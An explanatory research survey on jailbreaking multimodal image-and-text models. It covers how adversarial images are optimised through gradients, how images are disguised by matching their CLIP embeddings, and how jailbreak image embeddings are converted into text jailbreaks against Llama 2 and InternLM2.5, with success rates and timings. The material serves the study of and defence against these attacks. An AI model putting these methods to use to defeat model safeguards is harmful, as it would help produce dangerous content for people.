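# How jailbreaks of image-and-text models relate to jailbreaks of the language models inside them

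## How an image reaches the language model, and what "transfer" means here

Multimodal models are AI systems that work with more than one kind of data. The most familiar ones take images and text as input and write text, so a user can upload a photograph, ask a question about it and get a written answer. Most of these systems contain an ordinary large language model, called the language backbone, which developers usually trained on text before adding image input. A much smaller module turns each image into vectors that the backbone can process.

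Developers also train language models to refuse some requests, such as those for help with a crime. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model with this training comply anyway. The early jailbreaks were text, but a model that accepts pictures can also be jailbroken with an image. Since pictures and text end up in the same backbone, the two kinds of jailbreak might be interchangeable, but that depends on exactly how the picture enters the backbone.

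### From pixels to a prediction

LLaVA, an open system introduced in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023), is a convenient example. The pixels, x, first go through a vision encoder V, a network that outputs a list of feature vectors, roughly one for each patch of the picture. LLaVA's encoder comes from CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions. The feature vectors have the wrong length for the backbone, so a projector P (in the original LLaVA, a single matrix) maps each one to a vector of the right length. The results, P(V(x)), are image-derived embeddings.

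Text takes a shorter route. A tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the backbone looks up a fixed vector for each one in a table. These vectors are the token embeddings. From there on the backbone has only vectors to work with, and nothing in its arithmetic requires a vector to come from the table. So the system puts the image-derived embeddings in the same sequence as the token embeddings and runs the backbone on the lot. Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *LatentLens*, write the sequence as [p₁, …, pₘ, e₁, …, eₙ], with the p's from the picture and the e's from the text. The backbone then generates its answer y one token at a time, each conditional on everything before it:

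p(y | e, P(V(x))) = ∏ᵢ p(yᵢ | P(V(x)), e, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁)

Strike out P(V(x)) and this is the formula for an ordinary text conversation.

The picture takes up many positions in that sequence. LLaVA-1.5, the next version, turns a picture of 336 × 336 pixels into a 24 × 24 grid, or 576 vectors, according to *Don't Ask the LLM* (2026). Each vector has 1,024 numbers when it leaves the encoder and 5,120 after the projector, according to *X-LLaVA* (2024); 5,120 is the width of the 13-billion-parameter version. For the 7-billion-parameter version, *From One-to-One to Many-to-Many* (2026) lists 24 layers in the encoder, two in the projector and 32 in the backbone.

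Wang, Wang and Ding (2026), in *The Alignment Illusion in Multimodal Large Language Models*, call this projector design typical of current models. They also tested whether backbones use the image embeddings they receive through the projector. When they replaced all of these embeddings with random noise of the same magnitude in 13 models, accuracy on a standard set of questions about pictures fell by 38 to 50 percentage points in every model.

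### Vectors that need not be words

Researchers were tuning input vectors directly before most of these systems existed. In *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021) froze a language model, put extra vectors ahead of the text, and adjusted only those vectors until the model did a chosen task well. They called these vectors a soft prompt. A soft prompt steers the model much as a written instruction would, but its vectors need not match any token embedding. When they looked up the nearest tokens, they mostly found nothing readable, except when the vectors had started as the embeddings of the possible answers.

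An image produces a soft prompt indirectly, through V and P. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *MiniGPT-4*, a model of the same family as LLaVA, describe their projector's output as "a soft prompt for the LLM". Although a soft prompt can be any list of vectors, an image can only produce the lists that V and P are able to output. A 336 × 336 colour image has about 339,000 pixel values, and LLaVA-1.5 turns them into nearly 3 million numbers, so images can produce only a small fraction of the possible soft prompts. That fraction still includes jailbreaks. Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, optimised images against 30 different models, one at a time, and jailbroke the attacked model every time.

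Papers disagree about how far image-derived embeddings lie from token embeddings, which directly affects whether anyone can convert one into the other. *Too Late to Recall* (2025) ran 1,000 photographs through three LLaVA-style models and compared a sample of the resulting embeddings with the token embeddings by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The values clustered near 0. *Rethinking Visual Information Processing in Multimodal LLMs* (2025) found that the highest similarities were about 0.1 in a LLaVA model with a different backbone, and the closest tokens were often code fragments unrelated to the image patch. By contrast, *LangBridge* (2025) reports that image-derived embeddings lie close to the embeddings of tokens that describe what the picture shows.

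Some of this may be due to the choice of backbone. Krojer and colleagues had GPT-5 judge whether the tokens nearest each image vector described the patch. In models built on the OLMo backbone, 34 to 62% of the image vectors passed, compared with fewer than 20% in models built on Qwen2. They then compared the image vectors with the vectors that represent words partway through the backbone, after the surrounding sentence has influenced them. With this comparison, the share that passed rose from 32% to 68%, averaged over 15 models and all the layers they studied. Even image vectors straight from the projector best matched text vectors from the middle layers. So the image vectors carry meaning that language can describe, but they are closer to partly processed text than to the entries in the token table.

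### Frozen, fine-tuned and early-fusion models

Developers who add vision to a language model have to decide whether to change the language model's own weights. In *Multimodal Few-Shot Learning with Frozen Language Models*, Tsimpoukelli, Menick and colleagues (2021) kept a 7-billion-parameter language model, the backbone, frozen and trained only a vision encoder that turned each picture into two vectors for it. When they let the backbone's weights change as well, accuracy on unfamiliar questions about pictures dropped from 29.5% to 24.0%, which they attributed to having far less captioned-image data than text. Zhu and colleagues also kept the backbone frozen in MiniGPT-4. They trained one linear layer between an existing vision encoder and Vicuna, an open chatbot, and the main stage of training took about ten hours on four graphics processors. When a frozen backbone is given only text, it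 behaves exactly as it did before vision was added, and it refuses the same requests.

LLaVA is a fine-tuned design. Liu and colleagues first trained the projector with the backbone frozen, then trained both together on 158,000 examples of instructions and conversations about pictures. The resulting backbone is similar to Vicuna but not identical, and its refusals may have changed too.

Early-fusion models are not built from a separate language model. Meta trained Chameleon, the best-known example, from scratch on about 10 trillion tokens of mixed images and text, according to *Characterizing and Efficiently Accelerating Multimodal Generation Model Inference* (2024). Chameleon's image tokenizer turns a 512 × 512 pixel picture into 1,024 tokens from a fixed codebook of 8,192 entries, according to *MoMa* (2024). The model therefore receives a picture as a sequence of vocabulary tokens, as it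 does a sentence. It has no earlier text-only version that researchers could test for the same weaknesses.

### Refusals, and how researchers count their failures

A language model first learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text, some of it harmful. Developers then train it to give responses that people prefer, which includes refusing dangerous requests. Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, trace jailbreaks to shortcomings in this second stage. Sometimes the training to be helpful overrides the training to be harmless. In other cases, a request involves material that the first stage covered but the second stage missed, or covered so thinly that a small change to the input gets past the refusal. The researchers add that the second stage's coverage depends on the type of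 input, so a model trained thoroughly to refuse harmful text requests may have seen no images in that training.

Researchers measure an attack by running it on a set of test requests and reporting the attack success rate, the share of requests for which a judge decides the attack worked. The judge may be a person, a list of phrases or another language model. *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses against Multimodal Generative Models* (Liu, Cui and colleagues, 2024) defines the attacker's aim as maximising a harm score for the output while keeping the input innocuous enough to pass a filter, but it doesn't specify where the score comes from. A judge that only searches for stock refusal phrases will count an attack as successful when the model agrees and then trails off into nonsense, while a judge that grades the content will not. Switching from the first judge to the second therefore lowers the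 success rate even when the model's replies are the same.

Schaeffer and colleagues used the stricter kind. They had the language model Claude 3 Opus grade how harmful and how useful each reply was. Even so, models under no attack scored about 15% in one experiment and about 30% in another. When they tried an image on a model it was not made for, the score was about 40% in both experiments, a substantial increase in the first but a slight one in the second. They also measured how probable the harmful answers were under the model. In the first experiment, those answers became only slightly more probable, while the judge's score rose from 15% to between 40 and 60%. Percentages from two papers are therefore hard to compare unless both papers use the same judge and report scores with no attack.

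### Why pixels are easier to tune than words

Every step from pixel to prediction in a projector model is smooth or nearly smooth, so a small change in one pixel's brightness slightly changes the feature vectors, then the image-derived embeddings, then the probability of any given answer. The gradient gives the size and direction of that effect for every pixel at once. An attacker can use it to make small, repeated adjustments to the whole picture that make a compliant answer more likely. Niu, Ren and colleagues (2024) make their images this way in *Jailbreaking Attack against Multimodal Large Language Model*. Training such models works similarly. Tsimpoukelli and colleagues sent gradients back through a frozen backbone to improve the vision encoder, whereas an attacker keeps the encoder fixed too and changes the picture.

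Text can't be adjusted gradually in this way. No token lies one per cent of the way from "cat" to "dog", so an attacker has to replace whole tokens and test the result. With a vocabulary of 32,000, the size that Tsimpoukelli and colleagues used, a string of 20 tokens has about 10⁹⁰ possible values. The best-known search method, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which Zou and colleagues published in 2023, uses gradients to pick out promising swaps, but it still has to run the model on the candidates to find out which ones help. Niu and colleagues conclude from this contrast that multimodal models are harder to align than language models. Their argument holds best for attackers who have the model's weights, because computing the gradient requires them. Other attackers have to build the image on a different model and hope that it also works on the target.

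### Three things called transfer

"Carries over" can mean at least three things, and papers use the word "transfer" for all of them.

The simplest kind of transfer is to the same backbone. If a picture jailbreaks MiniGPT-4, we can record the vectors P(V(x)), discard the encoder and the projector, and feed the vectors to the frozen backbone in the same positions beside the same text. The backbone must assign the same probabilities as before, because it is doing the same computation. So the backbone itself has inputs that defeat its refusals, though someone typing text may not be able to exploit them, because typing produces only token embeddings. If the backbone was fine-tuned, as in LLaVA, its weights differ from those of the original Vicuna, so vectors that jailbreak LLaVA may or may not jailbreak Vicuna.

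The second sense is conversion to text, where someone replaces each vector with a token and gives the resulting string to the language model. This loses much of the information in the vectors. Choosing one token out of 32,000 conveys about 15 bits, while each vector contains several thousand numbers. If the highest cosine similarity between a vector and any token's embedding is 0.1, that token's direction accounts for one per cent of the vector's squared length. A jailbreak might still work after conversion if it depends on something coarse enough for tokens to express, and Niu and colleagues report that some do.

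The third kind is cross-model transfer, in which an attacker makes an image on one multimodal model and tries it on another. The pixels stay the same, but the second model has a different encoder V′ and projector P′. It computes P′(V′(x)), which may look nothing like P(V(x)), and passes the result to a backbone with different weights. Schaeffer and colleagues found almost no transfer of this kind across more than 40 models, although Niu and colleagues had reported a fair amount. An image that works for many different requests on a single model is usually called "universal", and neither group counts this as transfer.

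Whether attacks transfer doesn't settle whether a defence does, so developers who train a model to resist text attacks must find out separately if it resists images. A jailbreak image that nobody can turn into words might still trigger a safeguard that works on the backbone's internal states, because images and text pass through the same layers. But the safeguard might also miss the image if it puts the backbone into states that no text in the safeguard's training produced. Similarity scores between image and text inside the backbone are a poor predictor of which will happen. Wang and colleagues found that the standard scores stay high even when the image vectors are pure noise, because the shared weights push any input towards the same few directions.

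## First experiments on images that steer a language model

MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA appeared in the spring of 2023, and within months several groups were optimising images against them. The researchers had the models' weights, so they could compute gradients back to the pixels. They wanted to know how much control an image could give them over the written answer, and how that compared with text.

### Image attacks and text attacks in mid-2023

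In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) tried to make models write a chosen offensive word or short phrase. They counted an attack as successful if the phrase appeared anywhere in the reply. They began with text attacks, using two automatic search methods of the time, ARCA and GBDA, which could change up to 30 tokens of a conversation. ARCA's best success rate was 84% on GPT-2, an older model without safety training, 61% on LLaMA, and 8% on Vicuna, which its developers had tuned to avoid such output.

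To find out whether Vicuna was hard to attack or the search methods were poor, the team built test cases on GPT-2 for which they had already found a solution by brute force. ARCA solved 11% of these cases, and 31% when it could use ten times as many tokens. GBDA never reached 10%. Since both methods failed on most cases known to be solvable, their failure on Vicuna was weak evidence that Vicuna was safe.

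The team attacked LLaVA, two versions of MiniGPT-4, and LLaMA-Adapter, a related model that adds visual information inside the backbone. Starting from random noise, they adjusted each picture until the model began its reply with the chosen phrase, and this worked every time. The pictures for LLaVA needed only about a fifth to a third as much change as those for the other models, but the team did not determine why.

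Because the images proved that some input vectors make a safety-trained backbone produce harmful output, Carlini and colleagues conjectured that a better search might find text with the same effect. GCG came out a month later. In *Soft Prompt Threats*, Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024) cite GCG success rates of 99% on Vicuna and 56% on Llama 2, which had more extensive safety training. The 99% isn't directly comparable with the earlier 8% because the tests differed, but such a high rate leaves little doubt that weak search was the main reason Vicuna had looked safe.

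### One image for many requests

Carlini and colleagues aimed each image at a particular phrase. Qi, Henderson and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*, found that a single image could have a much wider effect. They collected 66 derogatory sentences, y₁ to y₆₆, and looked for the picture x that made the model most likely to write them, with no request alongside. In the notation of the previous section, they minimised

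−∑ᵢ log p(yᵢ | P(V(x)))

They then paired the optimised picture with 40 harmful requests in four categories, sampled ten replies to each, and judged the replies by hand. Compared with an ordinary photograph, the optimised picture raised the share of attempts in which MiniGPT-4 produced the harmful content from 26% to 79% for attacks on social groups, from 49% to 91% for disinformation, and from 50% to 84% for violence and other crime. The 66 sentences contained neither disinformation nor instructions for crimes, so the picture had weakened the model's refusals in general.

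MiniGPT-4 often complied with harmful requests even without an attack, so Qi and colleagues also tested a version of LLaVA built on Llama 2's chat model. They gave it 1,225 text openings that tend to draw out toxic language, and an automatic classifier scored the continuations. The attack image raised the share marked as toxic from 9% to 52%, so the effect wasn't limited to models with weak refusals.

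For comparison, Qi and colleagues ran a text attack with the same objective. MiniGPT-4 gives a picture 32 positions in the input sequence, so they allowed 32 tokens of text. The text search took about 12 times as much computation but fitted the 66 sentences less well than even the most tightly restricted image. The text attack raised the rate for attacks on social groups to 59%, but the rate for violence and crime was 24%, lower than with the ordinary photograph. The search method was older than GCG, and they cautioned that better methods might narrow the gap.

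### Images that imitate an instruction

Experiments with harmless goals are more useful than jailbreaks for learning whether a picture can give a model a specific instruction, because a jailbreak shows only that the picture has stopped the model refusing. In *Image Hijacks*, Bailey, Ong and colleagues (2023) started with a written instruction to treat the Eiffel Tower as having moved to Rome. They recorded the probabilities LLaVA gave to each possible next token with this instruction. Then they removed the instruction and adjusted a picture until the probabilities were about the same as before. Most of the text they used for this had nothing to do with the tower.

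Bailey and colleagues tested the picture on 20 new questions, and in 85% of cases LLaVA answered as if the tower were in Rome. With the written instruction that the picture imitated, it did so every time, and with an ordinary picture it never did. Asked which river runs beside the tower, LLaVA named the Tiber, so the picture had done more than make it repeat a sentence. The effect required large changes to the pixels, and it shrank and then disappeared as they kept the picture closer to an ordinary photograph.

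Images did far better than text at making LLaVA reply with one fixed sentence whatever the user asked. The best images succeeded every time, while GCG, a text attack, succeeded 13.5% of the time. However, only an exact match counted as a success, and most replies under GCG contained the sentence followed by some wrong tokens.

The image and text attacks performed more similarly on jailbreaks. The best image made LLaVA comply with 92% of 100 harmful requests, compared with 82% for GCG, the text attack, and 4% with no attack. An image whose pixels could be changed without limit reached only 64%. Bailey and colleagues suspected that this image was too specialised in producing the opening words of a compliant reply, without the answer that should follow.

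*Self-interpreting Adversarial Images* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), first titled *Soft Prompts Go Hard*, used images to set the language, tone or political slant of a model's answers. The researchers altered 15 photographs and asked three models questions about them. The models still had to answer correctly, so that a user would notice nothing odd. For comparison, the researchers gave the models the unaltered photographs with a written instruction. For each of five of the study's twelve goals, the table gives the percentage of answers that met the goal, first with the written instruction and then with the altered image.

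| Goal | MiniGPT-4 (text / image) | LLaVA (text / image) | InstructBLIP (text / image) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer in Spanish | 79 / 80 | 1 / 21 | 1 / 37 |
| Positive tone | 61 / 44 | 68 / 41 | 36 / 43 |
| Negative tone | 16 / 33 | 25 / 5 | 2 / 18 |
| Republican slant | 22 / 45 | 27 / 18 | 13 / 27 |
| Informal style | 60 / 18 | 2 / 36 | 99 / 21 |

Zhang and colleagues describe the images as comparable to written instructions, but the results vary a lot. Some images beat the text only because the text worked so badly. InstructBLIP's answers were negative 26% of the time with no instruction, so the 18% in the table is not a success.

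LLaVA and InstructBLIP almost never answered in Spanish when told to in writing, but they sometimes did when an image steered them to. The researchers suggest that training on image descriptions had suppressed some of the backbone's ability to follow instructions, and that the images recovered it. This could be true of LLaVA, whose backbone changed during that training. It doesn't fit InstructBLIP as well, because Qi and colleagues describe its backbone as frozen Vicuna. In InstructBLIP, the embeddings of an ordinary photograph may push the backbone towards a short English description strongly enough to override the written instruction.

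The models could still interpret the altered photographs. ChatGPT judged about 96% of the answers relevant to the question and the picture. Zhang and colleagues also tried jailbreak images made with Qi and colleagues' method, and ChatGPT judged none of those answers relevant. Jailbreak images of that kind seem to replace the picture's original content for the model, while steering images add to it.

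### How an image resembles a soft prompt

Qi and colleagues describe optimising an image as technically the same thing as tuning a soft prompt. The image is the more restricted of the two, because its vectors must have the form P(V(x)). If L is the quantity the attacker wants to make small and s is any list of vectors, then for prompts of the same length

min over s of L(s) ≤ min over x of L(P(V(x)))

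The best soft prompt is therefore always at least as effective as the best image. But images have a practical advantage. Zhang and colleagues point out that an outsider can put a picture where someone else's system will process it, but can't insert vectors into that system.

Schwinn and colleagues measured what soft prompts can do without the restriction to P(V(x)). They attacked text-only models, including Llama 2, Vicuna and Mistral, by tuning vectors placed after a harmful request. Even a single vector was enough for almost every request, though this count is generous because it includes any request that succeeded at least once during tuning. On Llama 2, the success rate for a single behaviour was 68.5% when they counted only the first reply that began as intended, and 100% over repeated attempts. A soft prompt tuned on some requests also worked on others. The published figures for images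 and soft prompts come from different models and judges, so we can't use them to measure how much the restriction hinders an attacker.

A soft prompt may still have a meaning that words can express. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) reports that, in a simple arithmetic task, a model could not interpret a trained soft prompt presented without context. When the question included the context in which the prompt had been trained, the model could often describe the prompt's effect exactly.

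### Images matched only to the encoder's output

The attacks so far used the whole model, from the pixels to the reply. Shayegani, Dong and Abu-Ghazaleh (2023), in *Jailbreak in Pieces*, used only the vision encoder, which in many systems is a publicly available copy of CLIP. They made innocent-looking pictures whose encoder output closely matched that of a picture of something prohibited. They paired each with a vague, harmless-looking question about whatever the picture showed, so the harmful subject reached the backbone only through the image.

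Three volunteers judged the replies across eight categories of prohibited content. The attack succeeded in 85 to 87% of attempts on LLaVA and 60 to 63% on LLaMA-Adapter V2. Shayegani and colleagues attribute the lower rates to that model's poorer understanding of images, and warn against taking them as a sign of safety.

This is good evidence that the effect comes from the embedding. If V(x) is nearly the same for two pictures, then so is P(V(x)), however different the pictures look to a person, and the backbone receives no other information about them.

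The researchers also tried matching the image to the embedding of a harmful phrase instead of a picture. CLIP also has a text encoder, and its training is meant to place captions near the pictures they describe. Images made this way succeeded less than 1% of the time. In practice, CLIP keeps images and text in separate regions, which is known as the modality gap, and Shayegani and colleagues suspect that the resulting images fell far from where real images lie. Bailey and colleagues had similar trouble in informal tests when they tried to move an image's embeddings close to those of a written prompt. They succeeded only when they matched the prompt's effect on the output. An image can therefore do much of what a text prompt does even if its embeddings are not close to the prompt's.

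### Whether images are the weaker channel

Two explanations for these results are more specific than the conclusion that a multimodal model is less well protected against images than against text, and they have different consequences for defence. One is that an attacker can adjust an image much more finely than a sentence. The other is that the models' safety training used only text.

An attacker can vary an image in far more ways than a short text. Qi and colleagues calculate that a small colour picture, 224 pixels on each side, has about 10³⁶²⁵⁰⁷ possible values, while a text of 32 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words has 10¹²⁸. *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations* (2023) measured how much control such freedom gives an attacker by changing the vectors inside text-only language models. The number of output tokens the attacker could dictate grew in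 proportion to the number of positions the attacker controlled. Fixing one bit of output took roughly 16 to 25 bits of input in models whose sizes differed by a factor of about 100.

At that rate, 32 text tokens of 15 bits each could force only one or two arbitrary output tokens. Ordinary sentences are easier to produce than arbitrary tokens, so this estimate understates what text can do. But it fits Bailey and colleagues' results, in which images did much better than text at forcing an exact sentence and only slightly better at jailbreaking. A jailbreak needs less control because, as Carlini and colleagues observed, a model that begins a harmful reply usually continues it unaided.

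Even the ten-point lead on jailbreaks may come partly from an uneven comparison. Bailey and colleagues gave GCG 32 tokens, which they say is the number of positions an image takes up in LLaVA. That figure is right for MiniGPT-4 but looks too low for LLaVA, which uses hundreds.

Adjustability also explains results that have nothing to do with safety training. Images made models answer in Spanish where written instructions had failed, though no developer trains a model to refuse to answer in Spanish. Schwinn and colleagues broke text-only models without images. Their results also support this explanation, but they don't rule out the other one, because a vector that matches no token is as unfamiliar to a model's safety training as a picture is.

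The best evidence for gaps in safety training comes from Shayegani and colleagues. They also adjusted the pixels of their images, but they did so to disguise a recognisable subject, without searching for inputs that defeat the backbone's refusals. The models complied because the harmful part of the request arrived as a picture. When the researchers instead adjusted images to target a text embedding, the attack almost never worked, so being able to adjust the pixels was not enough by itself.

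Both explanations are probably right, but for different attacks. Safety training that includes harmful pictures should help against images that are dangerous because of what they depict. It may help much less against images that an attacker has optimised through the whole model, because the attacker can repeat the optimisation on the retrained model.

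## Turning a jailbreaking image embedding back into text

The comparisons so far have set an optimised image against text found in a separate search. Niu and colleagues compared the two more directly by deriving the text from the image. They took an image that already jailbroke a multimodal model, recorded the vectors the backbone received for it, and looked for tokens with similar vectors. Then they gave the resulting text to the language model alone. *Efficient LLM-Jailbreaking via Multimodal-LLM Jailbreak* (Ji, Lin and colleagues, 2026) developed the method further and tried it on more models.

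How often this conversion works shows how many image jailbreaks have a text equivalent that someone could write down, and how many exploit weaknesses that can't be exploited by typing. In the 2024 experiment, a single converted text usually failed, but an attacker who could try several usually succeeded.

### The argument for converting an image

An image reaches the backbone only as a list of vectors, e₁ to e_L, so it can turn a refusal into compliance only through those vectors. For a frozen backbone, this follows from the design.

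Experiments have shown that some lists of vectors have this effect. Niu and colleagues optimised an image on 25 harmful requests against a version of MiniGPT-4 built on Llama 2, and it worked on 92% of 100 held-out requests. When they repeated this with the image's vectors placed after the written request, where GCG puts its text, the rate was 93%. The image didn't have to look like anything, because they were going to discard it. When they kept it close to a supplied photograph, the rate on new requests and photographs was between 0 and 38%, depending on the category of request.

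They infer that a text with similar vectors is highly likely to jailbreak the language model too, but this step is much less certain than the rest of the argument. Conversion replaces each vector eₗ with E(tₗ), the embedding of some nearby token tₗ, which introduces an error, eₗ − E(tₗ), at every position. For the text to work, the vocabulary must contain tokens near enough to the image's vectors, and the model must behave the same way despite the remaining errors. The backbone's arithmetic is smooth, so small enough errors do no harm, but we can't infer from this how small they have to be. As the first section described, some researchers found that even the closest token in a LLaVA-style model had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1. Even if we ignore differences in length, errors of that size are nearly as large as the vectors themselves.

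### Rounding to the nearest token

A two-dimensional example shows how conversion can succeed or fail. Suppose a vocabulary has three tokens, A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and D = (1.5, 1), and a model switches from answering in English to French whenever the coordinates of its input add up to more than 2. Of the three tokens, only D triggers the switch, because 1.5 + 1 = 2.5.

Someone tunes a picture until it produces the vector (1.4, 1.1). The coordinates add up to 2.5, so the model answers in French. The nearest token, D, is about 0.14 away and also makes the model answer in French, so converting the vector to text keeps the effect.

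Another picture produces (−0.2, 4). These coordinates add up to 3.8, well over the threshold, but those of the nearest token, B, add up to 1, so the model goes back to English after conversion.

Cosine similarity does not predict this failure. It is 0.997 between the first vector and D, and 0.999 between the second vector and B, so the conversion that fails has the higher score. Cosine similarity ignores length, and (−0.2, 4) had its effect mainly because of its length. Length matters less in a real backbone, because each layer rescales the vectors before processing them, but it still has some effect.

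The failure also doesn't mean that no text would work. D, the second-nearest token to (−0.2, 4), still makes the model answer in French, so someone who tried the two nearest tokens would have found it.

For each of the image's L vectors, Niu and colleagues list the K most similar tokens, then build a text by picking one token at random from each list. For example, five candidates at each of 32 positions would allow 5³² texts, or about 10²². GCG starts from the whole vocabulary, which for 32,000 tokens would allow about 10¹⁴⁴ strings of the same length. Using an image to narrow the choice should take much less work than searching over words, because the computer tunes the image by gradients.

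Writing the tokens out as text can introduce further errors, because the language model's tokenizer has to split the string again and may split it differently. For example, the tokens "un" and "do" might become the single token "undo", which has its own vector.

### What the converted texts did to Llama 2

Niu and colleagues compared their texts with the output of GBDA, GCG, PEZ and AutoPrompt, four methods that search for text directly. The table gives the success rate on requests not used in the optimisation. When a row allows several texts, a request counts as a success if any of them worked.

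| Source of the text | Texts per request | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GBDA | 1 | 0 |
| PEZ | 1 | 0 |
| AutoPrompt | 1 | 35 |
| GCG | 1 | 84 |
| Converted image, closest token at each position | 1 | 30 |
| Converted image, random draw from the lists | 1 | 33.8 |
| Converted image, random draws | 5 | 86 |
| Converted image, random draws | 20 | 93 |

The image worked on 93% of new requests, but the text made from its closest tokens worked on only 30%. The backbone and the position in the sequence were the same in both cases, so most of this drop must come from the conversion. A single converted text did about as well as AutoPrompt and much worse than GCG.

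Even so, 30% is a substantial rate for a string assembled this way. GBDA and PEZ also produced strings of odd tokens, but those never jailbroke Llama 2, so some of the image's effect seems to have carried over into the text.

The tokens closest to the image's vectors did not do consistently better than a random draw from the lists. They scored 30% against 33.8% on new requests, and 32% against 31.2% on the 25 training requests. If a text works because its vectors resemble the image's, the closest tokens should have done better, so it's hard to say what the text kept from the image.

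One possible reason is that all the candidates are poor matches, so it makes little difference which one is picked. *Contextualized soft prompts are interpretable*, a researcher's project page, describes a soft prompt that makes a model's answers more concise. The tokens nearest to one of its vectors include "London", a Bengali word meaning "of individuals" and a Chinese character meaning "to intimidate", all with a cosine similarity of about 0.09. That is only a little above chance. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, typical for a 7-billion-parameter model, a random vector would have a similarity of 0.06 or 0.07 with the closest of 32,000 randomly placed tokens.

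Image-derived vectors may have better matches than this soft prompt. But the closest tokens and random tokens scored similarly, which suggests that the jailbreak doesn't depend on matching each vector as closely as possible. It may depend on something that many of the candidate texts share.

### How much comes from repeated attempts

The best converted result, 93%, allowed 20 attempts for each request, while GCG's 84% allowed one. If each attempt works with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of N works is

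1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

With p = 0.338 and N = 5, the formula gives 87%, and Niu and colleagues measured 86%. Repeated attempts are therefore enough to explain the rise from 34% to 86%, even if none of the texts is better than the single random draw. On the training requests, the formula gives 85% and the measured rate was 76%, but with only 25 requests, that is a difference of about two requests.

For 20 attempts the formula gives 99.97%, well above the measured 93%. This is probably because some requests are harder than others, so p varies. When p varies, the overall success rate after several attempts is always lower than the formula gives for the average p. In the extreme case, no converted text works for a request, and more attempts don't help.

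The measured success rates are close to what we would expect if 7% of requests never worked and the rest worked on 36% of attempts. That would give rates of 33% for one attempt, 83% for five and 93% for 20, compared with the measured 33.8%, 86% and 93%. With 100 requests, a difference of three points could easily be chance. Requests probably vary in difficulty across a range instead of falling into two groups, but some must be much harder than average.

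GCG would also benefit from repeated attempts. If two GCG texts each worked on 84% of requests and failed independently, at least one would work on 97%. The true figure would probably be lower, because both would tend to fail on the hardest requests. Even so, getting 86% from five converted texts and 84% from one GCG text shows that conversion produces many weak jailbreaks, not that it finds better ones.

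That may be just as useful to someone running a model on their own computer. Niu and colleagues say the extra attempts add very little computation, since each one only requires running the model once. Extra attempts are riskier on a commercial service that suspends accounts after repeated suspicious requests.

Allowing many attempts also gives the judge more chances to make a mistake. Suppose a judge wrongly accepts 2% of failed replies. With one attempt, this adds at most two percentage points to the success rate. With 20 attempts, the judge would accept at least one failed reply for about a third of the requests for which every attempt failed. The definition of success therefore matters more in the bottom row of the table than in the others. Niu and colleagues count any relevant reply as a success, and for multimodal models they include replies that mostly repeat or rephrase the request.

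### A faster version on more models

Each attempt takes almost no effort, but counting attempts leaves out the time needed to make the image. Ji and colleagues measured how long each method takes to produce a text. They sorted harmful requests into nine categories, optimised on 15 requests from one category, and tested the text on the remaining requests in that category and on requests from the other eight. They used Llama Guard 2, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, to judge the replies. They chose an automatic judge partly because they had seen replies that agreed at first and then refused.

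The table below compares conversion against GCG and two other methods. AdvAttack combines a prompt template with a random search for extra tokens. The soft-prompt method tunes vectors directly, without an image, and then converts them to tokens. The first two columns for each model give average success rates in per cent.

| Method | Llama 2, same category | Llama 2, other categories | Llama 2, hours | InternLM2.5, same category | InternLM2.5, other categories | InternLM2.5, hours |
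|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Converted image | 84.7 | 78.6 | 0.37 | 84.6 | 79.7 | 0.42 |
| GCG | 74.7 | 80.1 | 11.2 | 49.7 | 42.4 | 6.5 |
| AdvAttack | 47.3 | 47.7 | 0.78 | 58.0 | 61.7 | 1.05 |
| Converted soft prompt | 33.2 | 37.3 | 0.32 | 53.1 | 54.9 | 0.40 |

On Llama 2, conversion took 22 minutes and GCG took more than 11 hours. AdvAttack was faster than GCG, but conversion took a little under half as long as AdvAttack. These are the times to generate one text when a suitable multimodal model already exists (MiniGPT-4 for Llama 2 and InternVL2.0 for InternLM2.5). If nobody has connected the language model to a vision encoder, the attacker would have to train a projector first. That took hours for MiniGPT-4, so conversion would save little or no time on a single attack, although the attacker could reuse the projector for every later attack on that model.

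On Llama 2, GCG did slightly better than Ji and colleagues' conversion method when the test requests came from other categories, 80.1% to 78.6%. Their claim that conversion beats all the other methods in every test therefore isn't quite right. On InternLM2.5, it had a clear lead throughout.

Conversion's lead was much smaller on HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. It succeeded on 72% of them with Llama 2 and 63% with InternLM2.5, while AdvAttack succeeded on 67.5% and 61.2%. GCG succeeded on about 30% with either model. AutoPrompt fell from 70% on Llama 2 in the first test to zero on HarmBench, so a method's ranking depends heavily on the choice of requests. Conversion's strong results on both sets are better evidence for it than its lead on either one.

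Part of the improvement since 2024 comes from the starting picture. Ji and colleagues first adjust a picture until its CLIP embedding is close to that of the harmful requests, and then optimise it through the whole multimodal model. Shayegani and colleagues had found that pictures matched to a harmful phrase in this way almost never work as jailbreaks by themselves. They seem more useful as starting points. The converted text's success rate was 75% when the process began with a random picture and 85% when it began with a matched one.

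In the same comparison, the matched image jailbroke the multimodal model on 80% of requests, five points less than the text made from it. This is surprising because conversion loses information, and in 2024 a single converted text did much worse than its image. The text's higher rate could come from drawing several texts for each request. The language model might also be more willing than the multimodal model to comply, in which case the difference between the rates doesn't reflect the conversion alone.

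Success on Llama 2 varied with the subject of the request. Texts succeeded on 98% of requests about financial crime, but on only 60% of those about hate and 44% of those about suicide and self-harm, even when the optimisation used requests from the same category. Ji and colleagues attribute this to more intensive safety training on those subjects. Texts made using requests from any category worked well on financial, property and cyber crime. If the requests that still failed after 20 attempts in 2024 were mostly about the better-protected subjects, this would explain why more attempts stopped helping.

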